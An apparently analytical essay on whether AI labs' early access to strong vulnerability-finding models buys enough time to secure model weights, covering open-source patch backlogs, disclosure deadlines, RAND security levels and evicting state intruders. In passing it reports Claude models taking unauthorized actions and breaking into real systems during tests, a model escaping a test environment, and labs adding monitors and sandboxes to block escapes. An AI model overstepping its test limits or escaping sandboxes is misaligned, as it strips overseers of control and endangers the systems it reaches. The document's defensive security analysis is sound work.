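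VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports far fewer fixes. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic names the affected project only after a ledger entry's period of secrecy ends, and VulnCheck complains that the updates come in infrequent batches, so the lower count may only mean that the ledger is behind the dashboard.

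VulnCheck also divides those 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, including flaws that nobody has reported to the maintainers who would fix them. It treats about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of its own findings. A better example of someone else finding a flaw first is from June, when VulnCheck found that the startup Aisle had discovered and fixed one well before Anthropic reported it.

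The figures 217 and 629 cover only Anthropic's search of open-source code, not repairs that Project Glasswing partners made to their own products. In its May update, Anthropic didn't say how many of their more than 10,000 serious flaws the partners had fixed.

### A volunteer team's inbox

A great deal of software relies on curl, a free tool for transferring data. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that curl's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week and usually sent a first reply within an hour. Most reports turned out not to be security problems, but finding that out could take several people several days. During one stretch of October 2026, the team got about ten reports a day.

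Curl then joined OSS Scanner, a free service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects on request and sends the results without human review. On 5 November, the team received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). The scanner rated 44 of them low in severity. By 14 November, the team had confirmed five and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs.

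*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own trial of the scanner had gone much better, with 85 of 97 findings meeting the company's criteria for disclosure. Curl may be an unusual case, but the difference could also come from who decides what counts as a vulnerability. A reviewer can confirm that a program misbehaves, but its maintainers can still decide that an attacker would gain nothing from it. Anthropic counts such "won't fix" findings in its 94.2 percent, so that figure overstates how many flaws maintainers will think are worth fixing.

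The searches can still be useful to curl. Stenberg joined the programme because Anthropic had recently found a serious flaw in it. But maintainers have to read the 40 unimportant reports to find the five that matter. Other projects have the same problem. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

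### Owners who repair their own code

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic says this is over ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported that customers of Claude Security, its product for scanning a company's code and suggesting fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after launch. They did so with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

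Anthropic published both numbers and sells the models behind them. It didn't say how many flaws customers found but didn't fix, so the share they fixed can't be compared with the 12 percent for open source. It also didn't say how serious the 2,100 fixed flaws were or how many companies fixed them.

Still, there are good reasons to expect owners to be faster. They have paid staff who know the code and can test a fix on their own systems. They don't have to persuade a stranger that a flaw is real, agree with the finder on when to publish it, or worry about breaking the software for thousands of unknown users. Mozilla pays people to work on Firefox and decides when to release a new version. Firefox is open source, so open code isn't what slows other projects down.

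Owning the code doesn't guarantee that its flaws get fixed, though. The security company ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or postpone findings without fully checking them, and they blame a lack of time, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

Models can also write fixes, and by June many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview for this. But people still have to check the fixes. SecurityWeek reports that a person must approve every fix that Claude Security suggests. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the US think tank CSIS, cites experts who warn that over 10 percent of AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities. It adds that the strongest results for AI repairs still come from pilots and controlled tests.

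### What a lab can repair itself

| Part of a lab's systems | Who can write the fix | Who installs it | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code the lab wrote | The lab | The lab | Days to weeks |
| Open-source components | The maintainers, or the lab for its own copy | The lab | Days to weeks for its own copy, often months for the official fix |
| Purchased software | The vendor | The lab | Weeks to months |
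| Cloud services | The provider | The provider, except for what the lab runs on top | Varies by provider |
| Hardware and firmware | The manufacturer | Usually the lab, with machines out of service | Probably the slowest |

The speeds are estimates, and the evidence for the first row is mostly indirect. In February 2026, Anthropic said it used Claude to review its own code and found it "extremely effective at securing Anthropic's systems", but gave no numbers. Checking the findings could still take a lab weeks. If a search of its own code produced 1,000 possible flaws, and its staff checked them as fast as reviewers have been checking Anthropic's open-source findings, the work would take about five weeks, which is most of the six weeks that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the model's public announcement. A lab's engineers could probably go faster because they know the code, and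 they could start with the parts nearest the model weights.

Anthropic's list of published flaws includes some in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, the web server nginx and the database PostgreSQL, which companies with large computer systems commonly use. Open-source licences let a lab change its own copy of such software, so it can write, test and install a patch while the maintainers' official fix is still months away. The low share of open-source flaws that have patches is therefore a bigger problem for hospitals and banks than for a lab that has the list of findings.

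A lab that patches its own copy of a project before the maintainers do has to maintain that version and reapply its changes whenever they release an update. A mistake in a private patch to an encryption library could also be worse than the original flaw. Anthropic says that the projects it searched underpin much of its own infrastructure, so some of the roughly 4,460 reported flaws without a patch are probably in software that it uses. It hasn't said in its updates on the programme whether it patches its own copies first.

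Companies can also pay for help fixing flaws. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell programme has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. It adapts each fix to the older versions that customers still run, so they don't have to upgrade first. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that IBM and Red Hat didn't disclose which libraries had the flaws or how severe they were, so outsiders can't tell how much the fixes matter.

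A lab usually lacks the source code for software it buys and the right to change it, so it has to wait for the vendor to fix any flaw it finds. *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* (Kumari) describes how an internal Claude model combined flaws in widely used products into working exploits. Google then patched 62 flaws in Chrome, and Apple and Microsoft also issued fixes. Those three companies can release updates quickly, but a small supplier of office or building-access software may take much longer.

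Cloud providers fix flaws in their own systems without customers having to do anything. Anthropic's list includes a serious flaw in Firecracker, the software Amazon built to keep cloud customers' workloads apart on shared servers. Only Amazon can update it across Amazon's cloud. The lab is still responsible for the operating systems, programs and settings it uses there. Google DeepMind's position is different because its parent company owns the cloud.

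Updates to firmware, the software built into a device, usually have to come from the manufacturer, and installing them can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips. A flaw in a chip's design is harder to fix, because nobody can change the chip after it leaves the factory and software can only work around the problem. Google has an advantage too, since it designs its own AI chips. A stronger model doesn't shorten these waits much, though it can identify which machines a lab should isolate in the meantime.

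### What a patch tells attackers

A published patch reveals the flaw to attackers, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. Models have made this faster. Help Net Security reports that attackers can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days and sometimes hours. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, working back from patches to exploits is one reason Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, is shortening its deadlines.

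GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. This matters a great deal because the benchmark supplies the faulty program and the patch, which are what an attacker has on the day a fix comes out. A state group with a downloadable model might never have found a flaw that Mythos found, but it could still exploit the flaw on any machine without the patch.

People who install a patch late can therefore be worse off for a time than if nobody had found the flaw. Suppose attackers have a 2 percent chance each month of finding a particular flaw by themselves, or about 6 percent over three months. If the maintainers publish a patch and a company takes three months to install it, any competent attacker can have an exploit for nearly all of that time. The patch is still worth having in the long run, because the chance that attackers would find the flaw by themselves reaches 52 percent over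 three years.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45 percent of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security.

A lab that finds a flaw in shared software can avoid this by protecting its own machines before the official patch comes out. If somebody else finds the flaw, the lab learns of it at the same time as the attackers and has to install the patch within hours or days. Since late October, the curl project has discussed its low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so attackers can read about one before the release that fixes it. A lab can read the same discussion and add the fix to its own copy early.

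New disclosure deadlines will give maintainers less time to fix flaws. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give them 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, and 45 days for the rest, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it quiet for 90 days no longer protects anyone. Project Zero will also reach a 30-day deadline in January 2028. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, suggested that Project Zero's new policy would put more pressure on already stressed defenders and warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", ITPro reports.

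Shorter deadlines help if maintainers respond by working faster, but the backlog of reports gives little reason to expect that. If they miss the deadline, attackers get the details of a flaw before users have a fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will agree to separate schedules for software that is hard to update, and that it was giving maintainers 30 extra days on serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline.

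Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details, down from 45. That delay does little to stop a state group that can work out the flaw from the patch. Nearly half of the providers in ENISA's survey would still have been exposed when the details came out.

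## Is the head start long enough to secure a lab?

In a middle estimate, a lab gets about four usable months, enough to close unneeded connections, cut the number of accounts that can reach the model weights and separate internal networks. Isolating the systems that hold the weights, getting better-protected chips and constructing secure buildings each take a year or more, and RAND considers these measures necessary against the most capable states.

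### Three estimates of the usable time

The formula adds the internal lead to the lag, then subtracts the lab's delay in putting the model to work and the months attackers recover through skill and tooling. The evidence gives rough ranges for the internal lead and the lag. Nobody has measured the two deductions, so their figures are judgements.

| Months | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
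| Internal lead | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Lag | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Lab's delay (judgement) | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Recovered by attackers (judgement) | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| **Usable time** | **0.75** | **4** | **8.5** |

Anthropic may have had Mythos Preview for about three weeks before its partners did, which is the shortest internal lead. No lab has documented a three-month lead, but one is plausible, since OpenAI may have been running GPT-6 Astra for more than seven weeks before its first customers got it.

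Anthropic's experience gives some idea of the lab's delay. Its staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February. About six weeks later, in early April, its security team started a company-wide hardening effort, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some security staff probably used the model before the effort began, so the middle case assumes a delay of one month.

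How much attackers can shorten the lag depends on which estimate of it is used. Better scaffolding might take up to three months off the seven-month lag, which comes from a long simulated attack. The four-month lag comes from short tasks, where scaffolding matters less, so subtracting three months from it would count the same effect twice. The unfavourable case instead subtracts two months, for human skill and for zero-days that attackers found or bought elsewhere.

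The result in the unfavourable case would be negative if an open model caught up in two months, as one did in Lebovic's small test. The three cases leave out attackers who are already inside the lab's network or who get past the safeguards on its product.

### What Anthropic did in the spring

Anthropic says it began the April effort because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were running AI agents on a scale that the company's usual access controls and monitoring weren't built for.

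It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer.

The transfer began in April (Fortune, 2026). It was temporary and mostly over by the time ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as a new step in response to the summer's incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests.

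Anthropic lists these results:

- fewer people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it
- internal services that check each other's identity before communicating
- fewer old configurations and shared services
- tighter isolation around the programs it runs
- better monitoring of its machines

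Much of this matches the advice that the Five Eyes intelligence agencies gave in June. According to CyberScoop, they named old systems, slow patching, unnecessary internet connections and weak access controls among the weaknesses that AI would exploit best.

In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. If skilled state operators could recover two months of the lag, they might have reached a similar level in June, about when most of Anthropic's teams finished. The work those teams finished was also only the quicker part of the job. It's unclear how much Mythos helped, because Anthropic credits the reassigned staff and doesn't say how much of the work its models did.

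The effort also gave too little attention to the environments in which Anthropic and outside companies tested its models. US congressman Greg Casar questioned Anthropic about the incidents that followed. A follow-up letter from his office points out that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents, which happened in another company's environment. Still, a state attacker who went undetected for three months would use up most of the four months in the middle case.

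### Pausing work to make it safer

After the incidents, Anthropic paused cyber tests and some higher-risk training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs models. By 31 August, Anthropic had built a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen, moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, and restarted both internal and external tests. Some training environments still needed human review or an updated monitor.

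OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. In August it announced isolated testing, limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption and protection for weights, and extra monitoring, according to SecurityBrief Asia. OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for all work involving Astra or cyber models, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until its engineers had moved them to the new standard. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that some frontier training stopped for two weeks.

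On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework. This means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later.

A pause stops a lab's exposure from growing while engineers work, but attackers can still get stronger models because Chinese developers keep training them. A pause can also add to the lab's own delay if the security team has to wait for the stricter environment too. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work there first, which would shorten the wait for some of the people who need the model for defence.

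### How long the slower work takes

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report and named several urgent measures. They include keeping all copies of a model's weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, setting up an insider-threat programme, and hiring outside experts to attack the lab's defences. RAND judged most of these feasible within about a year if a lab made them a priority.

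RAND estimated that the measures needed against the most capable states might take much longer, for example five years. One of these measures is a completely isolated network for training and research. Another is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, so that copying out several terabytes would take a very long time.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the labs, hopes to make SL5, RAND's highest level of defence, achievable sooner. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim for 2028 or 2029 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the group's first draft standard. They concentrate on what a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings, equipment and the ability to vet staff. They want labs to prepare early enough that they could put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

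Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027.

The table compares these durations with the three estimates. Where no source gives a duration, the figure is an estimate.

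| Work | Likely duration | Basis | Cases with enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the lab's own systems, correcting settings, closing unneeded connections | Days to weeks | Estimate | All three, for most of it |
| Stronger isolation and live monitoring for model tests | Two weeks to more than a month | Anthropic's and OpenAI's work in summer 2026 | Middle and favourable |
| Tighter access rules, hardware login keys, separate networks | Two to three months for the main steps | Estimate, based partly on Anthropic's spring effort | Middle and favourable |
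| Central storage for weights, insider-threat programme, outside attack tests | Up to about a year | RAND | None, if it takes the full year |
| Prototype of an isolated network | About six months | Anthropic, April to October 2026 | Favourable |
| Isolated networks in full use, supplier checks, deeper staff vetting | One to several years | Estimate from RAND and Thiergart and colleagues | None |
| New chip security features, secure buildings | Several years | Thiergart and colleagues | None |

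Hardware login keys are devices that staff use to sign in, which makes a stolen password much less useful. They are cheap and already available, so a lab mostly needs time to distribute them and find the old systems that don't support them. A frontier lab should have finished this work before 2026, since RAND includes the keys at SL2, the level meant to stop individual professional hackers.

RAND's one-year estimate also dates from 2024. If a lab started on the urgent measures then, it has had more than two years to complete them and shouldn't need a head start from a 2026 model.

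### What a strong model speeds up

A strong model speeds up reading code, rewriting it and testing defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's Sella Nevo notes that leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines. People can't read that much code, but a model can search a large part of it and help move programs off old systems. Anthropic already uses automated review of changes to its infrastructure code and has its models look for ways out of its sandboxes. OpenAI says it is investing in using its models to continuously test its internal barriers with simulated attacks.

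Anthropic also compared an automated attack system with people who competed for rewards to get past the chatbot filters that block biological weapons requests. The automated system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks to months. It beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. The test covered only chatbot filters, so a similar gain against a company's network is plausible but unproven.

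People still have to judge the results. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated checks flagged faulty training environments faster than staff could handle them. The company froze changes to those environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

Models help much less with purchasing, construction and hiring than with software. Suppose isolating the weights takes 18 months, with six months of software work and twelve months of ordering equipment, fitting out rooms and vetting staff. If a model makes the software work ten times faster, the project still takes nearly 13 months. Doing the two parts at the same time would help more, since the project would take twelve months even without the model.

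Under the draft SL5 standard, rooms with access to protected information would need continuous walls, floors and ceilings that block sound and radio signals, no windows unless safety codes require them, and entrances that admit one authorised person at a time. At least two approved people would have to be present whenever anyone was inside. The standard also calls for AI chips that protect weights even if an intruder controls the rest of the computer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor for this, and commercial chip security generally doesn't cover physical attacks. Labs have to persuade chip makers years in advance to change their designs.

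Staff also have to accept slower ways of working. Inside the most protected area, researchers couldn't write and run code interactively, because every program would first need testing and a digital signature. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between sites on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. Some of RAND's experts wanted to give at most a few dozen people access to the weights, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

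Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. He said the estimate was poorly calibrated, but a cost that high would explain why a company might hesitate to spend the money if its rivals aren't doing the same.

Finding zero-days is only a small part of SL5. RAND's overview lists 17 measures that SL5 requires beyond SL4, one of which is searching for unknown flaws. The others include supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers and eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4.

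### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't check most details of the labs' security. In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, though she said no lab states this publicly. Ladish made a similar guess in February 2024, placing most labs between SL2 and SL3. If these estimates still hold, most labs are at best close to stopping criminal groups and insiders (SL3), and well short of stopping leading state hackers.

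In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised an earlier Google DeepMind policy for planning only SL2 protection, on RAND's scale, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He also criticised an earlier OpenAI policy for making no concrete security commitments. OpenAI has since described stricter controls for Astra, but it hasn't rated them on RAND's scale.

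Anthropic describes its current protections as strong against "most attackers" who try to steal weights, but says it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. It publishes a redacted version of its roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full version with employees, its board and an oversight trust. The redactions have good security reasons, but they prevent the public from seeing which improvements are planned for July 2027.

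Independent reviews have so far covered incidents. ITPro reports that METR has published a review of OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic planned to work with METR on one of its own. A review of why a model escaped from a test can reveal weak monitoring, but it doesn't show whether a state attacker could reach the weights. Better evidence would come from attack tests by an experienced outside team with access to the lab's designs, code and insider accounts. RAND includes such tests at SL3. A lab could publish how many serious weaknesses the team found and how long it took to fix them, without revealing how to exploit them.

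### Does the head start renew with every model?

A supporter of the head-start argument could reply that the lab gets another chance with each new model. By the time attackers have something like this spring's model, the lab has a better one, so it never has to finish all its security work in a single four-month period.

This is a good reply for work that a lab can repeat quickly. If a lab can search its code and repair the flaws within two months of getting each model, and attackers need five months to catch up, the lab can stay three months ahead indefinitely. The same applies to checking settings, testing sandboxes and looking for accounts with too much access. These jobs also take less effort once a lab has automated them.

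Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. If each model needed an effort like the one in spring, which took two to three months, the company might spend around half its time on emergency security work. Later rounds should be smaller because some changes last, such as blocking outgoing network traffic by default. But Anthropic says its infrastructure was growing so fast that a fixed amount of security work couldn't keep up.

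Getting a new head start with each model doesn't help with work that takes longer than one head start. Suppose a lab needs two years to build an isolated system for its weights. It could get six new models in that time, each with a four-month lead, but its weights would remain on the old system until the project ended.

A lab can solve this problem by starting early, provided it keeps the slow work going. A lab that wants to finish a two-year project by July 2028 has to start by July 2026, before it knows exactly what the 2028 model will be able to do. RAND advises labs that need to reach several security levels within a few years to begin the slowest measures while still completing the easier ones.

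The SL5 Task Force's plan depends on this preparation too. Its six-month activation period is longer than the four months in the middle case, so a lab that started activation only when the new model was ready would probably finish late, even if it already had the buildings and equipment. It would have to decide on activation before or during training.

Anthropic's experience shows how urgent security work can delay longer-term projects. It launched a research project on extremely secure environments in April, then moved the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that the staff could work on its broader security improvements. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows and explored which systems would take longest to change. It planned to run some models for use in isolated environments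 "in the near future", but had mostly left physical security for later.

Anthropic may not have that long. It thinks its models could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams in some sensitive fields, including AI, as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use for SL5 is protecting a lab that is approaching fully automated AI research, and they hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. If Anthropic's earliest date is right, its models will reach that point at least a year before SL5 is ready.

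## Does a stronger model remove intruders who are already inside?

Fixing a software flaw stops other attackers from using it, but an intruder who already got in no longer needs the flaw. Google's investigators found that one group of suspected Chinese spies had been inside its victims' networks for an average of 393 days before anyone noticed. The middle estimate of a lab's head start is four usable months, less than a third as long. A stronger model can help a lab search for such an intruder, but removing one also takes good records, access to every machine where the intruder could be hiding, and several days of disruptive work.

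### What an intruder keeps after the repair

An intruder often gets in through one flaw or password and then collects other ways in. The easiest to collect are secrets, meaning the passwords, keys and certificates that computers accept as proof of identity.

Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored hacking group, got into Microsoft's corporate network in late November 2023 by trying passwords against many accounts until one worked on an old test account. According to Microsoft (2024), that account had permission to read a small share of the company's email. The group took messages from senior leaders and from cybersecurity and legal staff, initially looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft said no flaw in its products caused the break-in, so using a model to search their code would not have prevented it, although a check of old accounts might have caught the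 problem.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and said a week later that it had no evidence the group had reached its source code. In March, Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to get further in and had reached some source code and internal systems. Customers had shared some of the secrets in the emails with Microsoft, so Microsoft had to warn them. In February, the group had also increased some of its attacks, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold. Microsoft could shut the group out of the mailboxes, but the group still had everything it had copied.

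Stolen secrets can stay useful for years if nobody changes them, even if the software is kept up to date. An ARTEX operator used a 2022 copy of a Greek government body's mail directory against it four years later. Help Net Security reports that the organisation had probably never replaced the authentication keys in the copy, and that the operator's AI agents used them to pose as an administrator and read people's mail. The agents then reached the internal network with settings from one user's sent messages and a key that, by the operator's account, came from an email leak in May 2024.

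Intruders can also change the devices themselves. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from agencies in 13 countries, describes the methods of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, including the group known as Salt Typhoon. They altered routers to accept traffic from their own addresses, added their own login keys, and set up tunnels that blend in with normal traffic. A manufacturer's patch closes the flaw they came through but doesn't remove login keys they added afterwards.

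The same hackers moved from one company's network into another's through trusted connections. A small supplier can therefore be worth breaking into even if it has nothing the hackers want.

### How BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for a year

The figure of 393 days comes from *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google, whose Mandiant unit investigates break-ins for other companies. From March 2025, Mandiant investigated intrusions at American law firms, software providers and technology companies. Google attributes them to a group it calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups. The intruders' main backdoor was BRICKSTORM, a program that lets an outsider control a machine.

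The group put BRICKSTORM on appliances, which are special-purpose machines, such as firewalls, that can't run the security software companies install on ordinary computers. Companies also often leave appliances out of their inventories and central logs. From there, the group moved to servers that run many virtual machines (computers simulated in software). In at least two cases, it copied virtual machines that controlled logins or stored passwords. It never switched the copies on, so their security software didn't run.

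In several cases, the group also logged in to internal code repositories with valid passwords and downloaded the contents. Google thinks data from such victims could help the group develop zero-days. This is a particular concern for labs because intruders who have copied a lab's code can search it for flaws on their own computers with whatever model they have.

The average covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so it may understate how long the most careful spies stay. If an intruder had entered Anthropic's network on 24 February 2026, the day Mythos Preview became widely available to staff, and stayed for 393 days, they would be there until late March 2027. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 well within that time.

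### Removing an intruder, step by step

Eviction means removing an intruder together with every way back in. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* is the best-known plan for it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote it in 2021, after spies had hidden a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network-monitoring software. It has three phases: preparing, removing the intruder, and checking that the removal worked. Combined with advice from other agencies, the work goes roughly like this:

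1. Establish the extent. Investigators list every machine, account and supplier that the intruder may have touched. CISA treats machines as one network if they share account credentials or trust one another, so a lab may have to include a contractor's systems.
2. Preserve the evidence. Investigators copy logs, files and the contents of memory first, because rebuilding a machine destroys them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) and its partners in four other countries put this before any countermeasure.
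3. Cut all access at once. The accounts, tunnels, backdoors and supplier connections have to go together, or the intruder can use one to restore another.
4. Replace the secrets. Staff issue new passwords, keys and certificates for everything the intruder could have read. If they do this while a backdoor is still running, the intruder may capture the new ones.
5. Rebuild the machines from trusted copies. Staff have to check backups as well. In several cases the BRICKSTORM group had deleted its backdoor, and investigators found it only in backup copies.
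6. Watch for a return. CISA's plan includes steps over the 60 days after the removal, because the SolarWinds spies had shown "extreme patience", according to Alder, the editor of The HIPAA Journal.

CISA told leaders that removing the intruders would be complex and would require disconnecting their networks from the internet for several days. SoS-VO's *CISA*, a news summary for security researchers, puts this at three to five days. The plan was for government agencies, whereas a lab would lose revenue while disconnected because customers use its models over the internet. A lab that already keeps the systems serving customers separate from its research network could disconnect one and keep the other running.

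### Why a partial attempt warns the intruder

An intruder with several ways into a network learns that somebody is looking when one of them is closed. In one BRICKSTORM case, the group installed a new backdoor after the victim began investigating and set it to stay silent until a date months later. A victim that watched closely for only 60 days could have missed it.

The Hacker News (2026) reports another case from the security company Volexity, which calls the attackers VerdantBamboo and thinks they overlap with UNC5221. Volexity discovered the intrusion in September 2025, at least 18 months after it began. After the victim cleaned up its systems, the group came back. It signed in to the victim's firewall with an administrator's stolen password, gave itself remote access, and put two more malicious programs on a storage device, one of them probably a spare.

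Investigators then found that the group had also infected a firewall at the company that managed the victim's IT. Volexity believes the group first reached the victim this way. The first clean-up failed at step one because the victim had looked for the intruder only in its own network.

The more ways in an intruder has, the more likely investigators are to miss one. The BRICKSTORM group typically worked from one infected machine and kept two or more others as backups. If investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding each of three independent ways in, they have a 73 percent chance of finding all three. With ten ways in, including stolen passwords, the chance of finding them all falls to 35 percent.

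Waiting to learn the full extent of a breach is also risky, because the theft continues in the meantime. The NSA and its partners advise defenders to try to identify the full extent before acting, but to weigh that against the damage the intruder could do. For a lab, the right choice depends on how close the intruder is to the model weights. If there are signs of the intruder on the systems that hold the weights, the lab should probably cut those systems off immediately, even though the intruder will notice. The lab can't get stolen weights back.

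The people planning an eviction should also stay off the company's usual email and chat. Midnight Blizzard read the email of Microsoft's security staff, and the BRICKSTORM group sometimes targeted the mailboxes of system administrators, who would carry out much of the eviction.

### Has anyone removed Salt Typhoon?

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine large American telecom and broadband companies and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump when he was a presidential candidate. Two of those companies say they have removed the group. AT&T told Cybersecurity Dive that it detected no activity by state hackers in its networks. Verizon said it had contained the incident and that an independent security firm had confirmed this.

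Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doesn't accept these assurances. According to the committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, she said in February 2026 that AT&T and Verizon had refused to give Congress the security assessments Mandiant wrote for them. She also cited reports that the hackers were probably still inside American networks. A company could have good reasons to keep such an assessment private, since it may list unfixed weaknesses, but outsiders can't check the assurances without it. In earlier remarks on the committee's website, a senator said the FBI couldn't predict when there would be a "full eviction".

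CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows* gives technical reasons to doubt that the intruders are gone. Investigators would have to examine tens of thousands of machines at a single telecom company. Silas Cutler, a researcher at the security company Censys, said he had too few specific traces of the group to search for. The companies' statements also cover only one point in time, and a group that loses its access can often return through another flaw. Censys found that the number of internet-exposed devices of the types the group reportedly targets fell by only 25 percent between October 2024 and April 2025.

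Intruders should be easier to remove from a lab than from a telephone company. CyberScoop attributes much of the telecom problem to decades of mergers, which left companies with old and new equipment that wasn't designed to work together. Labs are younger and have built more of their own systems, but they still accumulate clutter, as Anthropic's spring hardening effort showed.

The telecom case also shows that a head start can go largely unused. Gallagher reports that in June 2022, more than two years before the break-ins became public, the US government received a study warning of "major structural vulnerabilities" in telecom networks. The government kept the study secret and didn't act on its findings, though it had far more time than any lab's head start provides. Senator Ron Wyden says publishing the study could have prevented the hacks. That is doubtful, because two former officials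 said the group used the best-known weakness in the study only for reconnaissance and got in another way.

### What a strong model adds to the search

There is little measured evidence of how well models find or remove intruders, so the argument for using them is based mostly on the work investigators have to do. The clearest example is Hugging Face, where a model went through thousands of logged events in hours.

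Google says that in the cases it studied, the BRICKSTORM group never used the same internet domain or copy of its malware on two victims. A list of known traces is therefore of little use, and investigators have to look for odd behaviour instead, such as a firewall logging in to somebody's desktop computer or a server being copied and deleted within minutes. Simple rules can catch both examples. A model could also examine events that no rule covers and check whether a maintenance request or a colleague's message explains them.

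A second job is comparing machines with a known good state. The NSA and its partners recommend checking devices' current settings against those the organisation approved. Ordinary software can list the differences. In a fast-growing lab there may be thousands, nearly all legitimate, and a model could help find the few that nobody approved.

A model can also help remove intruders faster. Companies put off replacing old keys partly because they don't know which programs depend on them. A model that has read the lab's code can list those programs, then write and test the changes. It can also write scripts to rebuild machines.

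False alarms limit how much a stronger model helps against intruders who are already inside. If a model reads a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have to check 1,000 false alarms a day, and a warning about a real intruder may be mixed in with them. When Anthropic automated its checks of training environments, its reviewers dismissed some correct warnings.

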